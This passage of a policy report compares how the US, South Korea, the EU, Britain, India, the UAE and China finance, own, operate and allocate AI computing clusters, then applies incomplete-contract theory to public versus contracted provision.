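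Argonne wanted to build its AI supercomputing center mostly without taxpayers' money. It estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment in its first 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center*. Smith (2026) reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that Nvidia had already agreed to be an "anchor partner" and supply the chips. The laboratory was still looking for one or more long-term partners to provide the infrastructure or assemble the system.

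The centre looks very much like Solstice under a new name, with the same number of chips, chip supplier and campus. The partner Argonne was seeking would do roughly the job that Oracle seemed to have in October 2025. However, neither Smith nor Washington Technology mentions Solstice or Oracle, and Argonne could in principle want two machines of this size. In either case, Argonne was looking for someone to pay for a 100,000-chip machine nine months after announcing one.

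Six billion dollars works out to $60,000 for each of the 100,000 chips, or more if the first phase installs only some of them. The hardware in the first Colossus cost about $35,000 a chip. Argonne's figure is probably higher partly because it includes infrastructure as well as hardware, and because the chips are newer.

Investors would need to recover this money, mainly from other organisations that use the centre if the department won't pay most of it. Argonne therefore asked who might "use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve" capacity there. It also asked how a consortium of universities and medical centres might work, so that their researchers could get more computing than any one institution could buy. If commercial customers reserve more of the machine, investors will find it safer to finance, but less time will be left for public research.

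Argonne left the important questions of control open, including how to govern the centre, who would have access and how to allocate computing time. Replies were due by 21 August. CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 research-computing organisations, replied with a request for an affordable tier for academic researchers and students. Argonne has published questions and answers on its request, but it is still unclear whether a formal competition will follow.

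### Data centres on federal land

The government can also contribute land. In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 of its sites where companies might build AI data centres and power plants. It later picked four to offer to developers first. These include the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons complex in South Carolina, and Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky.

Savannah River belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that manages nuclear weapons. After a competition, NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering and services contractor, in July 2026 to negotiate a lease (NNSA, 2026). Amentum would build a one-gigawatt data centre and about two gigawatts of generating capacity, first from natural gas and later from nuclear energy. The selection is not a final award, and the project still needs permits and safety and security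 reviews.

If one gigawatt is the power of the whole facility, the computing hardware would get roughly 670 to 830 MW. The site would then be in the same class as Meta's Prometheus and the Stargate site at Abilene, and far larger than anything a national laboratory owns.

NNSA has not announced that the government may use any of this capacity. The benefits it names are faster construction of AI infrastructure, more power for the grid and productive use of federal land, and it expects the project not to shift electricity costs onto other customers. An ordinary commercial data centre could provide all of these benefits.

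A landlord can use a tenant's computers only if the lease grants that right, and the same would apply to a lease at Paducah. Without that right, these would be national clusters only in the sense that they stood on US soil. Savannah River's lease isn't final, so NNSA could still ask for part of the rent in computing time. If it took 5% of a site as large as Prometheus, it would get about 38,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times Lux's capacity. It could also ask for the right to inspect the data centre, or for priority use of the chips in an emergency.

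The developer would want something in return for any of these conditions, such as lower rent. The government would do best to ask for them before it signs. Once Amentum or its customers have spent billions of dollars on the site, adding a condition would mean changing an existing contract, and they could refuse.

### Pledges, commitments and appropriations

The Genesis Mission also gets gifts. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies and other partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) puts Nvidia's share at $1 billion, AMD's at $500 million and OpenAI's at $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, therefore account for about $700 million. The recipient is the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February to bring in companies,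 universities and others.

The table sets the pledges beside the programme's other money. The fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026.

| Source | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Committed, according to officials |
| Companies and other partners | About $2.4 billion | Pledged, in tools and credits |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress rejected it |
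| Senate committee's draft for Genesis work in three of the department's offices, fiscal 2027 | At most $467.8 million | Not yet law |

The figures for the agencies and Congress come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, which gives a slightly higher industry total of $2.5 billion. The amounts in the table should not be added together, because the agencies' commitments may overlap with the appropriations and it is unclear how much of the $5 billion is new money. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the programme, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the programme.

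The department is running on stopgap funding at last year's level until 11 December. If Congress adopted the Senate committee's draft, the companies' pledges would nominally be worth about five times the year's appropriation for Genesis work. However, the pledges may cover more than one year, and Wilkinson does not specify the period.

The value of donated computing credits is also hard to judge. A credit lets researchers use a set amount of a company's computing, usually at the company's own prices. A hypothetical pledge of $100 million in credits at list price might cost the company $50 million to provide. If the laboratory could have negotiated a 30% discount, it would have paid $70 million for the same computing, and if it used only 60% of the credits, it would have saved $42 million. The company has an incentive to announce the list-price figure because it is the largest.

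Credits can still be very useful because they are available quickly and let a laboratory try several companies' models without buying a machine for each. But the researcher normally works on the company's cluster under its terms of use, so the company decides what may run. When the credits run out, the government has the research results but no hardware.

The department also required large teams applying to a $293 million Genesis Mission funding round to include a private partner. According to Wilkinson, more companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profit organisations.

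### Speed and scarce money

The Department of Energy's first argument for co-investment is speed. Its officials said in October 2025 that co-investment would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer from years to months. Lux took nearly 13 months from announcement to opening, while Frontier took about five years from the request for proposals to its full opening.

This comparison makes co-investment look better than it should, for reasons that have little to do with who paid. Lux uses chips that were already on sale, whereas Frontier had to wait for new ones. Lux also has about a tenth as many chips as Frontier and went into an existing computing centre. Frontier's five years include the competition between vendors, while Lux's 13 months leave out any talks before the announcement.

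When Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the two Oak Ridge machines, he described Discovery as the product of a competitive procurement and Lux as a new kind of partnership. If Lux skipped a full competition, that probably saved time, but the department could also save time by running a short competition for existing chips and paying for them itself. The argument that partnerships are faster would be much stronger if Lux could be compared with a machine bought that way.

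Argonne's experience is less encouraging. Private money speeds up a project only if investors are ready to provide it. Argonne was able to announce Solstice without an appropriation, but building it still seems to require billions of dollars from some source.

The scarcity of public money is a better argument for private financing. If the $6 billion for Argonne's first phase divides in the same way as Alphabet's investment, with about 65% spent on equipment that lasts six years, that equipment would lose $3.9 billion ÷ 6 = $650 million of its value each year. The Senate committee's draft provides at most $467.8 million for all the department's Genesis work, which would not cover this one machine's annual depreciation, even before electricity. Congress could appropriate more, as Gil is urging it to, but it has just turned down $1.2 billion, so a centre of this size may realistically not be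 built without private financing.

### Priority, vendors and later costs

The most obvious objection is that the partners get time that public researchers could have used. The department can answer that half of Lux is better than none of it, and that AMD's money helped to pay for the half that science gets. Whether this was a good bargain depends on a number that nobody has published. Let *p* be the share of Lux's lifetime cost that the public bears, after subtracting everything that partners contribute or pay for time. Since the Genesis Mission gets half of the time, each of its node-hours costs the public *p* ÷ 0.5 times the machine's average cost per node-hour:

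- If *p* is 30%, the public pays 0.6 times the average, a 40% discount.
- If *p* is 50%, it pays the average.
- If *p* is 70%, it pays 1.4 times the average, and the public is subsidising the other users.

The department could settle this by publishing the cost shares. It could give one percentage for the whole machine without disclosing chip prices, which companies might refuse to reveal.

Private projects on Lux can last up to five years, which may be most of the machine's useful life. If demand for Genesis time doubles in 2028, the laboratory may therefore have no unsold time left to give. Discovery should relieve some of the pressure at Oak Ridge when it opens in 2029. In later deals, a clause letting the laboratory buy back time at an agreed price would be a simple protection.

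Some worry instead about how the department picks its suppliers. In a co-investment, a company can improve its chances by offering money as well as a good machine. It has good reason to do so, because the winner gets a well-known customer and thousands of researchers learn to write software for its chips.

For Lux this objection is fairly weak. Frontier already used AMD chips, and AMD and HPE won a competition to supply Discovery, so Oak Ridge might well have chosen AMD anyway. The department can also point out that it is working with Nvidia at Argonne and AMD at Oak Ridge, so it does not rely on one chipmaker.

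The worry is more serious at Argonne. Nvidia was part of the proposed centre before the laboratory asked anyone else for ideas, and the centre would have about 25 times as many chips as Lux. Argonne has said it is open to more partners, but a rival chipmaker would struggle to supply much of a machine that already has a chip supplier.

The last objection is that private finance postpones public costs and may increase them. Somebody has to pay for electricity, staff and, after about six years, new chips. Private investors also usually want a higher return than the interest the government pays on its debts. The department can reply that it avoids a large purchase and can change suppliers when a contract or a batch of credits ends, instead of having to keep an ageing machine.

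That reply works for credits and short rentals, but it is doubtful for a $6 billion centre, because investors are unlikely to put up so much money unless customers commit to paying for years. If companies make that commitment, the department may keep its freedom but will have little claim on the computing time. If the department makes it instead, it gets the time but has to find the money every year, even if Congress does not increase its funding.

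## How other governments divide the roles

Argonne is still looking for investors, but South Korea has already offered companies a similar project, its National AI Computing Center, three times. Nobody bid in May or June 2025. One group bid in October, after the government had given up most of the control it originally wanted. The European Union, Britain, India, the United Arab Emirates and China have divided the roles in other ways.

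### South Korea's two failed tenders

The Korean government wanted a large cluster outside the Seoul area, at prices that universities, start-ups and small firms could afford. A new company would build and run it, with public bodies holding 51% of the shares and private investors 49%. Asia Business Daily's *Beyond China DeepSeek... AI Computing Center to Open in 2027* reported that each side would contribute 200 billion won (about $145 million) over six years. The project would cost up to 2.5 trillion won (about $1.8 billion), so the company would have to borrow most of the money, partly from the state-owned Korea Development Bank.

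The ministries' joint plan, 관계부처 합동's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025), set a quick timetable. Companies would bid by May 2025, the new company would be set up by October, and the centre would open around 2027.

Korea's three mobile carriers and its two big internet companies, Naver and Kakao, went to the briefing for bidders. None of them applied, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications*. The science ministry repeated the call on the same terms from 2 to 13 June and again received no applications.

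The harshest of those terms was a buy-back duty. The public shareholders could make the private ones buy their shares, with interest. Asia Business Daily wrote that this applied if the company closed down, while Bizhankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid* described a right that the government could use on demand. Either way, the private investors would have carried the public side's risk as well as their own. Say that each side had put in 200 billion won at the start, and that the company failed after six years with nothing left once it had repaid its loans. At 5% interest (an invented rate), the result would be:

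- The private investors lose their own 200 billion won.
- They must also buy the worthless public shares for 200 × 1.05⁶, or about 268 billion won.
- They are down 468 billion won in total, and the public side has made a profit of 68 billion.

The private partners would have taken this risk with a minority of the votes. Under the project rules, they would lead management, but an industry source told Bizhankook that the government could end up in charge as the majority owner. Companies also feared that the government would classify the centre as a public institution, which would bring state supervision of its budget and staffing. Korean law allows this if the government owns at least half of a company, or if it owns at least 30% and has effective control.

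Industry sources also doubted that demand for AI computing would last, and they objected to giving joint guarantees for a project with little prospect of profit, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*. Korea elected a new president on 3 June 2025, and some companies wanted to see the new government's AI policy before committing.

Most of these sources were anonymous, and companies hoping for a better offer have a reason to complain about the current one. But a ministry official acknowledged the criticism that limits on private autonomy had contributed to the failure, and the ministry then changed nearly all the terms companies had objected to.

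### The third tender and its only bidder

The government reopened the competition in September 2025. The table lists the main changes, most of them taken from Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*.

| Term | May and June 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholding | 51% | Below 30% |
| Protection for public money | The right to sell the shares back with interest | Preferred shares, with no buy-back |
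| Korean-made AI chips | Up to 50% of the total by 2030 | Bidders propose their own plan |
| Services and prices | Mainly private management under a public majority | The company decides |
| Tax credit on investment | 1–10% | 15–25% |

The state gave up its claim on the private investors and took preferred shares instead. If the company fails, preferred shareholders are repaid from what is left before ordinary shareholders. Keeping the state's stake below 30% removed the risk that the company would be classed as a public institution. The government also promised to favour the centre in its own AI programmes, which partly addressed the doubts about demand.

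Only one group had bid for South Korea's AI computing centre when the tender closed on 21 October, according to MLex's *Samsung SDS-led consortium sole bidder for South Korean AI computing center* (2025). Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, led the group and proposed a site at Haenam in the far south-west. Naver's cloud company, Kakao and the telecoms company KT also joined.

It is hard to say what changed the companies' minds, because the shareholding, the buy-back duty, the chip quota and the tax credit all changed at once, and the election was over. Bizhankook had reported in August that the ministry was considering a public stake of just under 49%. Nobody tested whether companies would have accepted a 40% public stake without the buy-back duty, so the government may have conceded more than it needed to.

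The partners signed their agreements in May 2026. Public bodies put in 116 billion won of the initial 400 billion won in shares and the consortium put in 284 billion, according to Money Today's *'AI 고속도로 심장부' 국가AI컴퓨팅센터, 삼성SDS가 맡는다* (2026). Samsung SDS holds 30%, slightly more than the public side's 29%, as Kim (2026), in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*, pointed out. (The consortium also includes the provincial government, so the total public holding may be a little larger.)

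These percentages say little about who will pay for the centre. The shares cover only 16% of its 2.5 trillion won cost, and the company still had to raise the other 2.1 trillion when the partners signed. The terms allow up to 2.5 trillion won in loans from state-owned banks:

- If private banks lend the 2.1 trillion, public money covers 116 ÷ 2,500, or about 5% of the cost.
- If state-owned banks lend all of it, public money covers (116 + 2,100) ÷ 2,500, or about 89%.

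Private loans for AI chips do exist in Korea. Commercial banks are arranging 10.7 trillion won in loans for a project that will supply chips to Naver's cloud company, according to The Korea Times' *KB Kookmin Bank to lead $9.45 bil. AI infrastructure financing* (2026). But that project expects long-term revenue from a large customer, while the national centre has to offer discounts to start-ups and universities.

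The state may still have some control through the shareholder agreement. Digital Today reported that the ministry, the public lenders and the consortium would settle the board's make-up and each side's rights and duties after the ministry picked a preferred bidder. By then the ministry had only one bidder to negotiate with. Kim notes that the government has not said how many directors the public side appoints, which decisions need its consent or how much capacity the company must keep for public-interest users.

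The government also hasn't said whether the agreement protects the public stake if the company issues new shares. The company might well need to issue them, since the centre is meant to grow from 15,000 chips in 2028 to 50,000 in 2030. If private investors bought another 400 billion won of shares and the public side bought none, the public stake would fall from 29% to 14.5%.

Construction began on 3 August 2026, and the company plans to start a limited service in 2027 from an existing Samsung SDS data centre (안, 2026, *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화*). The finished centre would be small by commercial standards. If its 15,000 chips were Nvidia Blackwells, it would have 2% to 3% of the present capacity of Colossus 2. The chip count is a planning target. A ministry official told Money Today (2026) that it could change with demand, and that this flexibility was one reason for using a joint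 company.

### The chips that Korea bought outright

While the tenders were failing, the Korean government also bought chips with its own money and paid cloud companies to house them, partly by letting the companies keep some of the chips for their own business. In the 2025 round, which had a budget of 1.46 trillion won, the Korean companies Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao installed 13,136 Nvidia chips and kept 2,680 of them. For the 2026 round, which has a budget of 2.08 trillion won, the science ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group, which will install 9,704 chips and keep 3,328. Kim gives these figures.

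The companies' share of the chips rose from 20% to 34%, but their share of the value was lower than 34% because the government kept all 2,016 of the newest chips, a generation called Vera Rubin, in the second round. Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) puts this year's purchases at the equivalent of about 19,000 B200s, a Blackwell chip, which is nearly double the actual number of chips. Without a price for the companies' services, outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair.

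Korea made these purchases quickly. The OECD reports that selecting the operators in 2025 took about a month. In 2026 the ministry chose them in June, and the first Vera Rubin chips had reached Korea by late November. The co-financed Lux, a rough comparison, took nearly 13 months. Delivery of the chips does not mean the service is working, but Korea's experience suggests that a government with cash can move about as quickly as a partnership if it buys existing products and puts them in existing buildings.

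The government owns the chips, but the cloud companies run the machines from day to day. They manage the user accounts, the storage and the software that decides when each job runs. Kim adds that a start-up may build its product around its host's other software during the subsidised period, and then find it cheaper to stay as a paying customer than to move.

Korea does run one large machine itself, the new national supercomputer Hangang, which belongs to a state research institute and has 8,496 AI-capable chips. It cost 382.5 billion won and is due to open fully on 16 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils $276 mil. 'Hangang' supercomputer* (2026). The ministries' 2025 plan scheduled the opening for the first half of 2026, so public operation did not prevent delays either.

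### The European Union buys time in advance

The European Union wants to buy computing time rather than a majority of the shares. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", which would be far larger than Europe's present public machines. Companies, investors and public bodies can form consortia to build and run them. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers, will purchase access together with 18 member states, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) reports that EuroHPC describes the public sector as an anchor customer whose spending lowers the risk for investors.

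Public money can cover at most 35% of the investment, and national governments must at least match what the EU contributes, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The EU would pay up to €500 million per site under one option and up to €1 billion under the other. There are to be four medium sites and three large ones, so if those options correspond to the two sizes, the sums work out neatly:

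- The EU pays at most 4 × €0.5 billion + 3 × €1 billion = €5 billion.
- National governments match it, which makes €10 billion of public money.
- With the €20 billion that the EU expects from private investors, the total is €30 billion, and the public share is one third.

The 18 governments have pledged about €3 billion and would need another €2 billion to unlock the full EU contribution. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the money actually committed at about €1 billion. Much of the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

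The 35% cap applies to public investment, so it doesn't guarantee public users 35% of the computing time. If a site costs €4 billion to build and another €2 billion to run over its lifetime, public bodies that contribute €1.4 billion would cover 35% of the investment but only 23% of the full cost. If time were allocated in proportion to funding, their fair share would be somewhere between those two figures, depending on who paid for electricity and staff.

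Buying in advance also moves some of the risk of weak demand from investors to taxpayers. If a government pays for hours its researchers don't need, it has to resell or waste them. The Dutch government refused to join, saying in a March letter that its budget had no room for the commitment and that it did not want to tie itself to a large advance reservation.

Bids to EuroHPC were due on 12 November, but it extended the deadline for one of the two lots to 30 December. Spain's consortium, which includes the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander and Telefónica, is competing in that lot. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants the first phase of each site running within 18 months, so the earliest large sites would open around mid-2028.

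Each medium site must have at least three times the computing power of JUPITER, Europe's largest public supercomputer, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich*. The German research ministry gives a figure of more than 100,000 chips per site. The chips will probably come from the United States, because the EU has signed letters of intent on supply with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

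### Britain's public machine and private zones

Britain pays for a fairly small public cluster and leaves the large ones to companies. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, cost the government £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, which gives it less than 0.4% of the capacity of Colossus 2. HPE built Isambard-AI, and the university runs it with its own staff. Researchers apply for time through public competitions, and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, also uses it.

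The private sites are in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government promises faster planning decisions and help connecting to the power grid. It has named zones in Oxfordshire, north-east England, Scotland and Wales. Companies finance and own the data centres in them and choose their own customers. In September 2025 OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale, a British cloud company, announced Stargate UK, a project that included a site in the north-eastern zone. OpenAI said it would consider using up to 8,000 chips at first and 31,000 later. Even the first stage would have been larger than Isambard-AI.

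Zone status does not in itself oblige a company to go ahead or give the government any computing time. The proposed lease at Savannah River does not give the government computing time either. If electricity prices rise or a customer pulls out, the company can shrink its plans, and the government will have put effort into a site that serves fewer people than it hoped. Britain could ask for computing time for public use in exchange for quick planning decisions and grid connections, but developers might then choose a country that asked for less.

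### India pays by the hour

India's government invites companies to offer chips at an hourly price for its main AI computing programme, instead of buying machines itself. It asks them to match the lowest bid for each type of chip and puts those that agree on an approved list. The list includes Yotta, Tata Communications and Jio, and by late 2025 the companies on it had offered more than 38,000 chips. In February 2026 the government said it would add 20,000 more.

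Start-ups, universities and public bodies apply to the government for time. If it approves a project, it pays up to 40% of the price. The average price in the first round was about 116 rupees ($1.35) per chip-hour, so the subsidy was worth up to 46 rupees and the user paid about 70. The government set aside roughly 45.6 billion rupees for computing over five years. At 46 rupees an hour, that would subsidise 990 million chip-hours, enough to run all 38,000 chips continuously for three years.

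The companies bear the cost of idle machines under this arrangement, because the government pays only for hours that people use. The government can also give one developer a large block of time, as it did when Sarvam AI, which is building a language model for Indian languages, received 4,096 H100s for six months. But the companies can sell to customers who pay more, and listing a chip does not prove that it is installed and available. If the companies don't renew their contracts, the government has no hardware of its own to use instead.

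### Emirati money, American operators and American licences

Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, reverses the usual arrangement. G42, a local AI company with close ties to the state and chaired by the president's brother, owns the site and is building the cluster. Two foreign companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are to operate it with Nvidia chips. The plan is for a gigawatt of power and up to two million H100-equivalents, with the first 200 MW due in 2026.

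The owner cannot fill the buildings without US permission, because Nvidia needs a US licence to sell its most advanced chips to the Emirates. The US government attaches conditions on security and reporting. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42. Even if G42 used all of them at this site, they would be roughly 4% of the full plan. According to Reuters, an earlier draft agreement would have let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

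The licences had influenced G42 long before that. In late 2023 its chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 a few months later, under security assurances that the two governments had helped arrange.

The Emirates still gain a very large site, rental income and a place in the American supply chain, and a US company would find it hard to abandon a cluster it depends on. But although the cluster will be on Emirati soil and Emirati-owned, American engineers will operate it under American security conditions.

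### China's state carriers and idle centres

In China the state is on both sides of many deals. The three state-controlled telecoms carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, build AI clusters and rent them out. One China Mobile centre in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, has about 20,000 AI chips. Local governments have built many smaller centres, often through their own investment companies, and hired a carrier or technology firm to run them. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for their own clusters. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

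Some of China's publicly built computing centres were little used. Chinese news outlets reported in early 2025 that as much as 80% of newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Reuters reported that July that many centres were running at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus. Many local officials had approved centres to attract investment, without first finding customers. They often chose remote places with cheap electricity, which suit training but not services that need a quick response. Some centres also mixed chips that worked poorly together.

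These figures are estimates from a period of rapid construction, and demand for running AI models has since grown a great deal, so the share of idle chips may be much lower now. When these estimates were made, the companies training China's best models were short of good chips, so a country can have many chips in total while its most important users lack the ones they need. China's experience makes the Korean companies' doubts about demand seem more reasonable.

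### Control without ownership, and ownership with dependence

The six governments have produced eight arrangements, if Korea's purchases and Britain's zones count separately. This table gives the roles.

| Arrangement | Who finances it | Who owns the chips | Who operates it | Who allocates time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's national centre | Companies, public bodies and lenders | A company with 29% public shares | The same company | The company, with discounts for some users |
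| Korea's chip purchases | The state | The state and cloud companies | Korean cloud companies | The state, for the chips it keeps |
| EU gigafactories | At least 65% private | Probably the winning consortia | The winning consortia | Public bodies, for the time they buy |
| Isambard-AI | The British state | A public university | The university | Public bodies |
| British growth zones | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies |
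| India's approved providers | Companies, with subsidised hours | Companies | Companies | The state, for subsidised hours |
| Stargate UAE | Mainly G42 | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Probably OpenAI |
| Chinese public centres | State carriers and local governments | The same bodies | Carriers or contractors | The owner or operator |

Their size and progress differ just as much.

| Arrangement | Chips | Public share of cost | Status in early December 2026 |
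|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's national centre | 15,000 by 2028 | 5% to 89%, depending on the lenders | Under construction |
| Korea's chip purchases | 22,840 in two rounds | All of the purchase price | Second round arriving |
| EU gigafactories | Over 100,000 per site | At most 35% of investment | Bidding partly open |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | All | Open |
| British growth zones | Up to 8,000 in Stargate UK's first stage | No fixed share | Varies by site |
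| India's approved providers | Over 38,000 | Up to 40% of the hourly price | Open |
| Stargate UAE | Up to two million H100-equivalents | Undisclosed | First stage due in 2026 |
| Chinese public centres | About 20,000 at Hohhot | Varies | Open, some with idle capacity |

India does not own the machines, but it decides who gets the subsidised hours and has pushed the price down. That gives it one of the six decisions that make up control of a cluster. The approved companies still hold the passwords and can stop a job. The EU could get more control because it will sign its contracts before the sites are built, so it could write in inspection and security terms. Korea's government had the same opportunity, but it was negotiating with a single bidder after two public failures.

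The United States owns no part of Stargate UAE, yet it has the strongest control of any government without ownership. It sets security conditions and can withhold the next shipment of chips. Its influence is greatest while the site is still growing. Once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, it can threaten to refuse spare parts and new models, but it can't easily take back the chips it has allowed Nvidia to deliver.

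Britain owns Isambard-AI, and Korea owns Hangang and the chips it bought, but both countries depend on foreign suppliers. The risk depends on whether foreigners supply the chips or operate the machine. If Nvidia stopped selling to Britain tomorrow, Isambard-AI would keep running, but the University of Bristol would gradually run short of parts and software updates, and it would have a serious problem in about six years, when the chips needed replacing. A foreign operator could lock the owner out within minutes. Bristol avoids that danger by employing its own engineers, and Korea reduces it by using Korean cloud companies. Abu Dhabi depends on foreigners for both chips and operation.

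Friendly countries can't take the supply of chips for granted either. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including India, the Emirates and several EU members, among them Poland, which is now competing for a gigafactory. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

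Governments can reduce their dependence on foreign chips by using domestic ones, but this is expensive. Korea dropped its quota for domestic chips to attract bidders. Its national centre will instead have areas for testing Korean chips, so that customers who prefer Nvidia don't have to bear the risk. Many would prefer Nvidia because, as Kim explains, developers have built their programs around its software, and moving them can mean rewriting a lot of code. China has been stricter. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. This protects the centres from further US export bans, but their operators have to use slower chips and less mature software.

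## The economics of owning and contracting

A government that wants computing can own a cluster or pay a company for time on one. The choice matters because real contracts don't cover everything that might happen. If they did, a company and a public agency would have to deliver exactly the same service, and it would hardly matter who owned the cluster.

### Gaps in a ten-year contract

Economists call a contract incomplete if it can't specify what happens in every future situation. All long contracts are incomplete to some degree, but a ten-year contract for AI computing is an extreme case. A ministry that signed one in 2016, before researchers invented the type of model behind today's chatbots, could hardly have written rules for guarding a trained model worth billions of dollars.

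In the Fernhill example, a science ministry has bought ten years of computing time on an invented cluster. In the fourth year, the ministry decides that part of the cluster must come off the internet so that nobody can steal the models on it. The contract doesn't mention this. The work would cost the cloud company that operates Fernhill $2 million. Moving the research elsewhere would cost the ministry $20 million, because its researchers have fitted their data and software to this machine. The company can therefore ask for anything between $2 million and $20 million. If the two sides split the difference, the ministry pays $11 million, which is $9 million more than the work costs.

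This is the hold-up problem. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied transaction costs (the costs of making, policing and changing deals), traced it to investments that are worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. The ministry could choose among many suppliers before signing, but afterwards it depends on one. Williamson focused mainly on the resulting waste, such as months of haggling while the models stay exposed. Putting both sides under one owner can avoid some of that waste, though large organisations have their own bureaucratic costs.

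Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains that he, Sanford Grossman and John Moore asked who has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. They called this the residual control right and argued that owning an asset means having that right. In Hart's example, a power plant opens next to a coal mine and signs a long contract that doesn't fully define how pure the coal must be. Years later, the mine can deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig, and charge extra for anything cleaner. If the power plant had bought the mine, it could order the cleaner coal.

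In this theory the two sides always reach a sensible deal in the end, so haggling wastes nothing. The loss comes earlier, when they decide what to build. A power plant that expects the mine to demand better terms later may build somewhere less convenient. Fernhill's researchers might likewise cause a loss that no invoice would show, by writing software that runs on anybody's chips but is slower on Fernhill's than software written for them.

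Ownership has drawbacks too. If the power plant buys the mine, the mine's manager needs permission to try out her ideas and will get only part of the benefit, so she has less reason to come up with any. Hart adds that buying the mine achieves little if nobody else can run it, because the manager can then demand a huge pay rise. Fernhill's ministry would be in that position if it bought the chips and only the cloud company's engineers knew how to run them.

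The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole found a weak point in the theory. They showed that rational parties could write a procedure into their contract, with heavy fines for false claims about costs, that would serve the same purpose as ownership. Hart answers that he knows of no contract that uses such a procedure, and he has concluded that people are less rational than his models assumed. According to VoxEU, nearly all of his recent work leaves the original theory aside. The theory's foundations are therefore unsettled, but the contracts that ministries have to work with in practice do have gaps.

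### A model of cutting costs and quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used these ideas to ask when a government should contract out a service. Their main example was prisons. A manager runs a facility for a fixed price or wage and can put effort into two things:

- Effort *e* goes into saving money. It lowers costs by *c*(*e*) but harms quality by *b*(*e*).
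- Effort *i* goes into improving the service. It raises quality by β(*i*), after subtracting what the improvement costs.

The effort itself costs the manager *e* + *i*. Leaving out constants, the total surplus for the government and the manager together is

*S* = *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + β(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

The government and the manager can both see these effects, but neither could prove them in court, so the original contract can't cover them. The two later bargain over the effects and share any gain equally.

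A private contractor that owns the facility can cut costs without anyone's approval. It keeps all of the savings and bears none of the harm, so it continues until one more unit of effort saves only one unit of cost, where *c*′(*e*) = 1. It is paid for a better service only if the government agrees, and then it receives half of the gain, so it stops improving quality where ½β′(*i*) = 1.

A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The government takes the harm into account, so the two sides bargain over *c* − *b* instead of *c*. The government could replace the employee and still use part of her idea. The share of the gain that depends on her staying is λ, between 0 and 1, and she gets half of that share. She chooses *e* so that (λ/2)[*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)] = 1, and *i* so that (λ/2)β′(*i*) = 1.

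As a result, the contractor cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. The employee does too little of both, and she improves quality less than the contractor unless λ is 1.

Which is worse depends on the numbers. Let *c* = 4√*e*, β = 4√*i* and λ = 0.5, and start with mild harm, *b* = 2√*e*:

- The contractor sets 2/√*e* = 1, so *e* = 4, and 1/√*i* = 1, so *i* = 1. The surplus is 8 − 4 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 3.
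- The employee sets 0.25/√*e* = 1, so *e* = 0.0625, and 0.5/√*i* = 1, so *i* = 0.25. The surplus is 1 − 0.5 + 2 − 0.0625 − 0.25, or about 2.2.

Contracting is better in this case. If the harm is severe instead, with *b* = 3.6√*e*, the contractor doesn't change his behaviour, because he never took the harm into account. The employee almost stops cutting costs.

| | Mild harm: contractor | Mild harm: in-house | Severe harm: contractor | Severe harm: in-house |
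|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost saving | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Harm to quality | 4 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Quality improvement | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
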